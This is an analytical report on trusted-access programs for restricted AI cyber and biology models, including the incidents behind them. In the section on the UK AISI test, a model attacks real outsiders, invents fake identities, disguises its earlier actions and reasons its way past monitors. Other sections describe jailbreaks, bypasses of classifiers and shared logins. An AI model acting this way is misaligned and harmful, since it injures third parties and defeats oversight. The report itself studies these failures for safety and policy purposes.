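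OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the company's vetting measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside other safeguards. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much misuse gets through.

The membership figures are old and vague. The April figures, "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, described an expansion that was just beginning. In June, CyberMaterial reported that about 30 partners had the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many customers now hold Blue or Red approval, how many applications it has rejected, or how many approved customers it has caught misusing their access. The completion rates show how much the tiers allow, but without numbers on misuse, outsiders cannot tell how often the wrong people get access.

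### Trusted access for biology

OpenAI runs a similar scheme for GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences research model launched in April 2026, out of concern that it could help somebody design a dangerous pathogen. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the first customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute, and that OpenAI reserved access for organisations that do legitimate research, work to improve human health and maintain strong security. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations with business contracts can apply, but only approved users get access, and API use needs separate approval. Laboratories at American universities apply separately. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes another tier, which lets vetted organisations use the general-purpose models for biological work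 if they supply extra information about themselves and their plans. Both schemes are for organisations, so a biologist who works alone has no equivalent of Daybreak Blue.

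## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a short list of organisations, whereas OpenAI began with an identity check that almost any developer could take and added its restricted models later. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 participants it had picked for Project Glasswing, an effort to secure the world's most important software. Other security teams could not apply for a Mythos model until October.

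### Project Glasswing

Anthropic explains in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. The first participants included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The 150 added in June included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. IDM reported that each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Unauthorised users had already got into Mythos Preview in April, despite the restrictions on access.

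Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 were rated critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

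These are counts of flaws found, and a flaw stays dangerous until somebody repairs it. When it launched a wider security effort on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model as two products, described in its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 was the same model without the cyber safeguards, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it.

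As with OpenAI's Astra, anyone who got past the public model's safeguards would have much of the access that approved customers had. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, which is a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to rule such methods out, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

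About a week before the launch, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. Anthropic mostly gave up on precision with Fable 5. It said it had deliberately made the filters stricter than ideal so that it could release the model sooner, and most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

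Anthropic suspended both products on 12 June after a US government order and later restored them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* said a new classifier would wrongly flag routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic loosened the filters with Fable 5.1, around the start of September. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, ordinary users could now ask the model to find vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them, and penetration testing requests still went to an Opus model.

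Anthropic describes the improvement as 60 per cent fewer false positives in one place and about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session in another. These are different measures. Some of the drop in interventions came from Anthropic allowing a kind of work it used to block. That part of the drop is weak evidence of how well the classifier separates defenders from attackers.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that flagged cyber requests normally go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. The restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is not far ahead of Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 89.6 per cent on the CVE Rediscovery test, compared with 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. So it makes sense that Anthropic also blocks most cyber work on the public version of Opus 5.5 and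 requires customers to apply to have those blocks reduced.

### The three tiers

Customers apply through the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which began in April 2026 with one level of access. That level reduced the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos. On 6 October Anthropic merged the program with Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the three new tiers let a team apply for the access that suits its work. The table follows Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as it stood in early December.

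| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
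| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls the applicant attests | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login; API keys replaced every seven days; company accounts and devices; outbound network controls; background checks | As for Red Team, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

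Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, so an independent researcher who passes an identity check can use Anthropic's most capable cyber model with reduced safeguards, although Anthropic limits what the researcher may do with it. OpenAI reduces refusals for individuals only on older or smaller models.

From 15 December 2026, Defense customers must also use phishing-resistant login and give up long-lived API keys, which Anthropic recommends replacing with Workload Identity Federation. As Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* explains, a customer's software proves its identity when it makes a request and receives a credential that soon expires. A stolen credential therefore stops working sooner than a stolen long-lived API key would. In the Console, Anthropic's control panel for API customers, the upper two tiers already require API keys to be off.

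Anthropic strictly enforces the user limits in the upper tiers. Only members of the team named in the application can have access, and every administrator counts as a user. If a company using the Console has too many users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

Defense Access is much looser. Anthropic advises customers to give access only to people who do security work, but on the Team plan, which suits small companies, access is switched on automatically for every user. A receptionist gets the same reduced safeguards as a security engineer, and so does an attacker who takes over either account.

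All tiers prohibit mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a service so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion and election interference. They also prohibit any request with stated malicious intent, though an attacker can easily avoid this rule by not stating their intent.

For Specialized Access, an organisation must show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain what work it cannot do under Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough by itself. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Glasswing's members moved into this tier without new approval for the current models.

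Members of the older CVP did not have to reapply, whereas the EU required its account consignors to requalify. One approval email dated 2 September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), says the company had adjusted the safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described". Anthropic had at least read a description of the work, but some early approvals came within hours.

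### A small testing firm applies

Take a penetration-testing firm in Ohio with six employees and no professional accreditation. It wants Red Team Access, so it needs an Enterprise or API account, and one of its administrators fills in a single application for the whole firm. It has to supply the following:

| What the firm supplies | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Legal name, address and a business registration at least one year old | All of it, in a public register |
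| A government photo ID for the person applying, and perhaps a live selfie | Anthropic's identity check covers this |
| Public information about its testing services | That the page exists; the firm may have written it itself |
| At least two testers with offensive security certifications | The certificates, if the issuer has a public directory |
| A redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months | Little, unless a client agrees to answer questions |
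| A description of its work and how it will use Claude | Very little in advance |
| The six security controls in the table of tiers | Mostly nothing; the firm attests to them |

Anthropic prefers links to registries and certification directories, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. It can also check whether an account uses the firm's email domain. But it has to rely on the firm's own statement that it ran background checks on its testers and that they use only company devices. By contrast, an auditor who visits a known consignor in air cargo asks to see the recruitment records.

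The certificates are the most useful evidence because people have to pass a technical exam to get them, but they only establish skill, which an attacker could also have. The one-year age requirement has the same weakness as the Canadian test for parcel senders, which uses 90 days, and an attacker could also buy an existing company. The requirement should still stop people who want an attack tool within a month of deciding to get one.

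Instead of meeting this list, a firm can offer one stronger proof, such as a testing accreditation, full membership of an international forum for incident-response teams, or a recent CVE credit, which is public acknowledgement that the firm found a flaw in someone's software. The credit looks like the easiest of these to obtain, and AI has made it easier. Fable has been able to search for vulnerabilities since September, so a firm with an ordinary subscription might find one, report it responsibly and apply with the credit. This would be honest work, but it is weak evidence that the firm has experience testing clients' systems.

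In-house red teams must meet a longer list of requirements. They must name the team's leader and supply proof of the company's security programme, such as a current security certificate. They must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The list for testing firms does not include that confirmation, although the tier covers only authorised testing and a contract might show the client's consent.

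If the Ohio firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that access while it waits. If Anthropic rejects its application, the firm can reapply after seven days. The short wait is reasonable because honest applicants often just need a better document, but it also lets dishonest applicants keep improving their paperwork.

### Passing the access on

Even with Red Team Access, the Ohio firm could not yet use the model on a client's network. A CVP tier covers work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and independent research to find and report flaws. Work for customers requires a separate application for each service or product, a limit similar to the one known consignors face.

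The firm would apply to run a managed service. The firm's staff operate the model, review the results and give the client finished work, such as a report or repaired code. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. The firm has to describe the service, name a security contact and have a company officer sign off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

Customers can run a constrained product, such as a scanner, themselves, but they cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic was not accepting applications for constrained products when it relaunched the CVP in October. It now accepts them for defensive products if it can retain the data. It does not yet approve unconstrained products, in which customers might type their own instructions to the model. Anthropic can remove participants from the programme for serving customers without approval.

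Anthropic explained the reasoning in August, when it began using Mythos 5 in Claude Security, its code-scanning tool. It said the danger is greatest when someone can steer the model directly, and that a customer who can only receive a suggested patch has far less room for misuse.

That is right for patches but less so for reports. A list of weaknesses in a company's network is useful to anyone who wants to break in, even if a human tester has edited it, so it matters a lot who owns the network. In October Anthropic described managed services as work on systems the customer owns or operates, and the testing firm is in the best position to check this. But if a fraudster hires the firm to test a competitor's website and forges the permission, the firm could pass every check on itself and still help the fraudster. A regulated agent in air cargo has a similar problem, because it may have good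 security of its own but handles goods from people it hardly knows, though it can at least X-ray the goods.

### Why Anthropic keeps the data

Anthropic normally requires CVP members to let it retain their prompts and the model's answers so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos and Fable models, the usual retention period is 30 days. When Anthropic introduced this rule in June, it said the data would help it detect misuse, such as attacks spread over many requests, and find and reduce false positives. It promised to log all employee access to the data, not to train models on it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

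Banks, hospitals and security firms may have good reason not to let another company store their prompts, which can describe unfixed weaknesses. An organisation that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the CVP's models with zero data retention, but only for internal work.

Anthropic is also preparing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer will store the data in cloud infrastructure it controls, where automated checks will scan the data, and by default the customer's staff will do any human review. This should work well against a stolen login or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch both. If the customer is dishonest, its review is much less useful, and Anthropic has to rely on the automated checks.

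The retention rule is also why only customers with a retention exemption can currently join the CVP through Amazon Bedrock, a service through which businesses can use Claude. The CVP normally requires that people can review the automated safety flags, which Bedrock does not yet support. In July, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, the older programme was not available on Bedrock or Google's equivalent. Customers can now use the CVP through Google, but they must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location.

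### Who gets refused

An honest organisation with good security can still fail. In the October version of its help page, Anthropic listed what it considers:

- whether the organisation's main business is defensive
- whether Anthropic can confirm who it is and what it does
- the legal and regulatory environment, including the risks of diversion and compelled access
- whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers
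- the tier it wants

Diversion means the capability reaches someone Anthropic did not approve, for example because an employee passes it on. Access is compelled when someone with power over the organisation, most obviously its government, forces it to hand access over. An applicant can do little about the risk of compelled access, because better security and more certificates will not change the law where it operates. The EU's cargo rules make a similar distinction by exempting some countries from the requirements for inbound flights, regardless of the individual shipper.

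Anthropic says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or police, because those customers might repurpose what they receive. It gives no threshold for any of these factors, so a rejected applicant may not learn whether the problem was its paperwork, its country or its customers. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only American organisations could use it, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit more organisations in the US and abroad.

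### The Life Sciences Verification Program

CVP approval does not change the safeguards on biology. Biology has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government and opened to a first group of participants by September. Members use Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research, while its other safeguards stay in place. Among its reasons for restricting this work, Anthropic cites a test in which Mythos models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It warns that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. An August update, described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent, which mostly helped people asking about health or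 schoolwork. Professional research questions still go to an Opus model unless the user has been through the programme.

### What users reported

The public accounts of the CVP in use date from the spring of 2026, when it had one tier and covered only Opus and Sonnet. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), Helton, a security worker, describes asking Claude in April about new configuration options in a common programming tool. A classifier blocked the question, so Helton applied to the CVP and was admitted a few days later. The terms still ruled out work such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, but Claude wrote ransomware when Helton asked for it.

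In late May, AppSec Santa (2026) reported that a classifier had blocked defensive work, and that approval came about three hours after the applicant filled in a free online form. The article was fairly forgiving about the block. Fortune (2026) also reported complaints about blocked requests when Fable 5 came out, and an Anthropic representative acknowledged that there would be more at first.

Sunglasses, a small security vendor, had a better experience. After joining the CVP, it tried three requests. The model answered the two defensive ones, and the safeguards blocked the openly malicious one.

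Helton's test and this one are consistent, because a safeguard can stop one malicious request and miss the next. Both involved too few attempts to estimate how often prohibited work gets through. Helton's result shows that an approved customer could do something the approval expressly excluded, so the prohibition then depended partly on the customer's willingness to obey it. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of the October tiers. Anthropic still warns members that classifiers may block work their tier allows.

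## Failures of restricted access to AI models

Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's checks are meant to keep dishonest applicants out of their trusted tiers. But in three failures that came to light in 2026, no one is reported to have lied to get into a trusted tier. Outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview with the help of a contractor's login. Resellers opened thousands of ordinary Claude accounts for customers Anthropic refuses to serve. A government body authorized to run Mythos 5 found that the model had attacked people who had nothing to do with the body's test.

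All three incidents involve Anthropic's models, partly because companies differ in what they have published. OpenAI also had an incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### A contractor's login

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to participants in Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

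Anthropic's spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the company also said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not say whether anyone had gained access, but it would probably have denied the report if it thought it was false.

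The rest comes from Bloomberg, which relied on an unnamed source, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that member's credentials and guessed where the model was, using information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. The passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* suggests that Bloomberg's source was the contractor's employee, who would know how the group got in but would also have a reason to make the access look harmless.

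The demonstration is fairly solid evidence for the central claim, but what the group did with the model is harder to check. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used it for harmless tasks and not for cyberattacks. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

The group got in through a contractor that needed access to do its job. Nobody has reported that the group came in through any of the Glasswing partners, which Anthropic had picked itself. Anthropic presumably approved the contractor, and the contractor presumably chose its employee, but nobody approved the other people in the forum. A pre-employment check like those in air cargo might not have helped, because someone who enjoys hunting for unreleased AI models can have a clean record. A security key would have made the login harder to share,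 but a willing employee could still have typed in friends' requests.

Nothing public suggests that Anthropic's own monitoring caught the group. The company said it was investigating a report, and *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 23 April, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. SiliconANGLE says the users reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. Monitoring that looks for dangerous requests is unlikely to catch an intruder who makes only harmless ones. If the group had started asking for exploits, Anthropic might have noticed sooner, but perhaps only after the model had supplied some.

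David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies, which made a leak almost inevitable. The number of users clearly does matter a great deal. If, for illustration, each of 2,000 users independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of lending out their access, there would be about an 86 per cent chance that at least one did. For 25 users, the limit in Anthropic's strictest tier today, the chance would be about 2.5 per cent. Lindner also thought that if a random forum could get in, China already had, but this is a guess that nothing in the reports supports.

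Anthropic does not seem to have published the outcome of its investigation. Soon after the report, VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed how the users got in, whether it had cut them off, or whether they had used the model's offensive capabilities. Anthropic has not publicly linked the incident to the security requirements for partners that joined Glasswing in June. Those requirements applied to partners, but the weak point in April was a vendor.

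### Resellers and their fake accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of getting around this restriction by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The purpose was distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

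These were ordinary accounts, not trusted-tier ones. The Cyber Verification Program did not begin until April. But the case is good evidence that people will put a lot of effort into evading a rule about who may be a customer. Anthropic also said that fraudsters most often exploited accounts for education, security research programmes and start-ups. It did not explain why, but perhaps these accounts offered some advantage to anyone who claimed a status that Anthropic had trouble checking.

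According to Anthropic, the developers went through commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other models. A proxy service passes its customers' requests to Claude through a large number of accounts that it controls, so Anthropic sees the account but not the customer. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so anyone who looked at a single account would have seen mostly innocent requests.

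Spreading requests across many accounts also keeps each one inconspicuous. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 700 each, which a small company's customer-service chatbot could easily reach, though some accounts must have been much busier. Banning accounts one at a time achieved little, because the network replaced each banned account with a new one.

Anthropic identified the three developers by comparing accounts with one another and with outside information:

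| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

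Anthropic could learn little from the requests until it looked at them together. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, as many honest customers do. It became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

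These signals would be much less effective at detecting someone misusing a trusted tier. A developer that trains a model on Claude's answers needs a huge number of them, which creates a recognizable pattern of use, while someone who wants to break into one company may need only a few good answers. A reseller would struggle to get 20,000 fake firms through the checks for a trusted tier, but might need only one approved firm that secretly passed on other people's requests, and that firm's traffic would look like a busy security company's.

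Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was behind each campaign, but it describes the metadata without publishing it. It also used the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the online reaction was sceptical. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The complaint about double standards is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the accounts were fake.

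Lichtenberg's article, published the day after the accusation, contains no response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, and a public answer from any of them is hard to find. The detailed account therefore comes only from the accusing side.

Anthropic responded by tightening verification for the three kinds of account that fraudsters had exploited most. It also built tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts and began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms, so without sharing, each company might see only part of a campaign.

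### An honest tester and a model that attacked strangers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests advanced models, often before their public release. As a trusted testing partner, it can switch off the developers' cyber classifiers to find out what a model can do. In July 2026 it gave several models a hacking exercise in which each had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI left the models connected to the internet so that they could download tools.

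UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. It proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look innocent. It also sent messages and files to real people and left public notes that later runs found and used. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

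The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice it until 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Before the team noticed, luck limited the damage, as did the caution of the maintainer and of a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

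AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it seem that the exercise could not be solved within its intended scope. But the model behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

In October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why the model did this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

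During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether better information would have stopped it. On long tasks, the software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the situation.

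After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked when it resumed the task, including in every sample with 16 added statements. A section telling it not to attack worked much better, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. A customer therefore can't vet a model by asking it which actions are acceptable.

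Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's excuses "motivated reasoning". For example, the maintainer's project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which let the model carry on. Such arguments can also mislead a monitor. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model justified its actions in its reasoning.

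AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 looks far safer than Mythos 5, but the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. AISI could not tell how much of the improvement came from that suspicion. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point. The result for Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs the model stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

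The rates also depend heavily on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of its simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, a hundred times AISI's figure for attempted delivery. The two tests measured different things, so neither figure predicts how often a customer's model will misbehave.

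AISI would presumably pass any check that OpenAI or Anthropic makes on an applicant. It was who it said it was, its purpose was legitimate and it had permission to turn the filters off. These checks concern the person who sets the task, but in July the harmful choices came later, when Mythos 5 selected a target that nobody at AISI had mentioned.

A trusted tier makes this problem worse. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) notes that developers design cyber classifiers to block this kind of unsanctioned activity. When a provider relaxes them because it trusts the customer, it also removes a barrier to attacks by the model that the customer never asked for.

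In August, AISI stressed that the public could not use the models in the form it had tested. This is less reassuring for approved customers, because Glasswing partners had Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. The nearly impossible tasks may have been unusual, but a penetration tester could easily give a model a hard problem and an internet connection.

Anthropic found four similar incidents in exercises built by another testing partner. The partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million other transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

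AISI is now restricting which parts of the internet its test models can reach, adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checking that models can solve each exercise in the intended way. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for behaviour it might have missed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its July incidents and AISI's on poor operational security, motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to eWeek, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. It also kept its next model out of AISI's pre-release testing. A pause is understandable after such an incident, but an outside tester had exposed this behaviour.

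### Sorting the failures

In the Mythos Preview incident, people other than the account holder used a genuine login, so it was a case of stolen or shared access. The nearest equivalent in air cargo is tampering at a handoff, when someone else gains access to an approved shipper's goods. The most useful defences limit how many people hold access and tie each login to one person and device, while more paperwork from the account holder would add little.

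The reseller networks relied on false identity. They also involved shared access, because the proxy services' customers used accounts they had not opened. But none of those accounts had an honest holder, so stricter sign-up checks could have stopped some of them, and comparing accounts exposed others. If an approved security firm resold its access without permission, sign-up checks would not detect it, and that failure would belong in the same category as the Mythos Preview case.

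AISI's test caused harm, or came close to it, even though nobody had stolen a login or lied about who they were, so vetting customers would not have helped. The controls AISI is now adding around the model could have helped. Anthropic's two upper tiers already require outbound network controls, but Anthropic relies on the customer's word that they are in place.

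## The June 2026 US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and who decides whom to trust

On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to cut off every customer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the partners it had picked for Project Glasswing. Nobody has reported that the partners as a group had misused the model. The order was based on nationality and location, which a customer cannot change by improving its security.

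### A voluntary framework

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of testing AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

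All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. It also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

Anthropic was already cooperating with the US government. In its 9 June launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it promised to add Mythos partners "in consultation with the US government". According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

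### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central demand, that Anthropic get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

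American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, but a Canadian on a work visa in Texas is. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Read literally, its wording about destinations also covered an American who used the model from Paris.

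The letter required a licence and did not mention Americans in the United States, but they lost access too. Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. It knew which organisations used Mythos 5, but presumably not the nationality of every employee who logged in.

### What prompted it

Lutnick wrote that the models might be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The immediate cause of the order was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

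The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called it a narrow method that found minor flaws. Anthropic also said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

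Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried could write the same exploit. This is good evidence that the reported technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the next technique might give them. The government does not seem to have published an assessment that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

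A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which partners already used without the cyber safeguards. Concern about who those partners were might explain it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials thought Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If that was the reason, the government overruled Anthropic's judgement of a particular customer by stopping access for all customers.

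Politics may also have played a part. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. That makes the order look selective, although it does not prove a political motive.

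### Whether access is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two provisions Lutnick relied on. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation allows the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence because of a risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries. The regulation's focus on certain countries fits badly with a licence requirement that covered the whole world.

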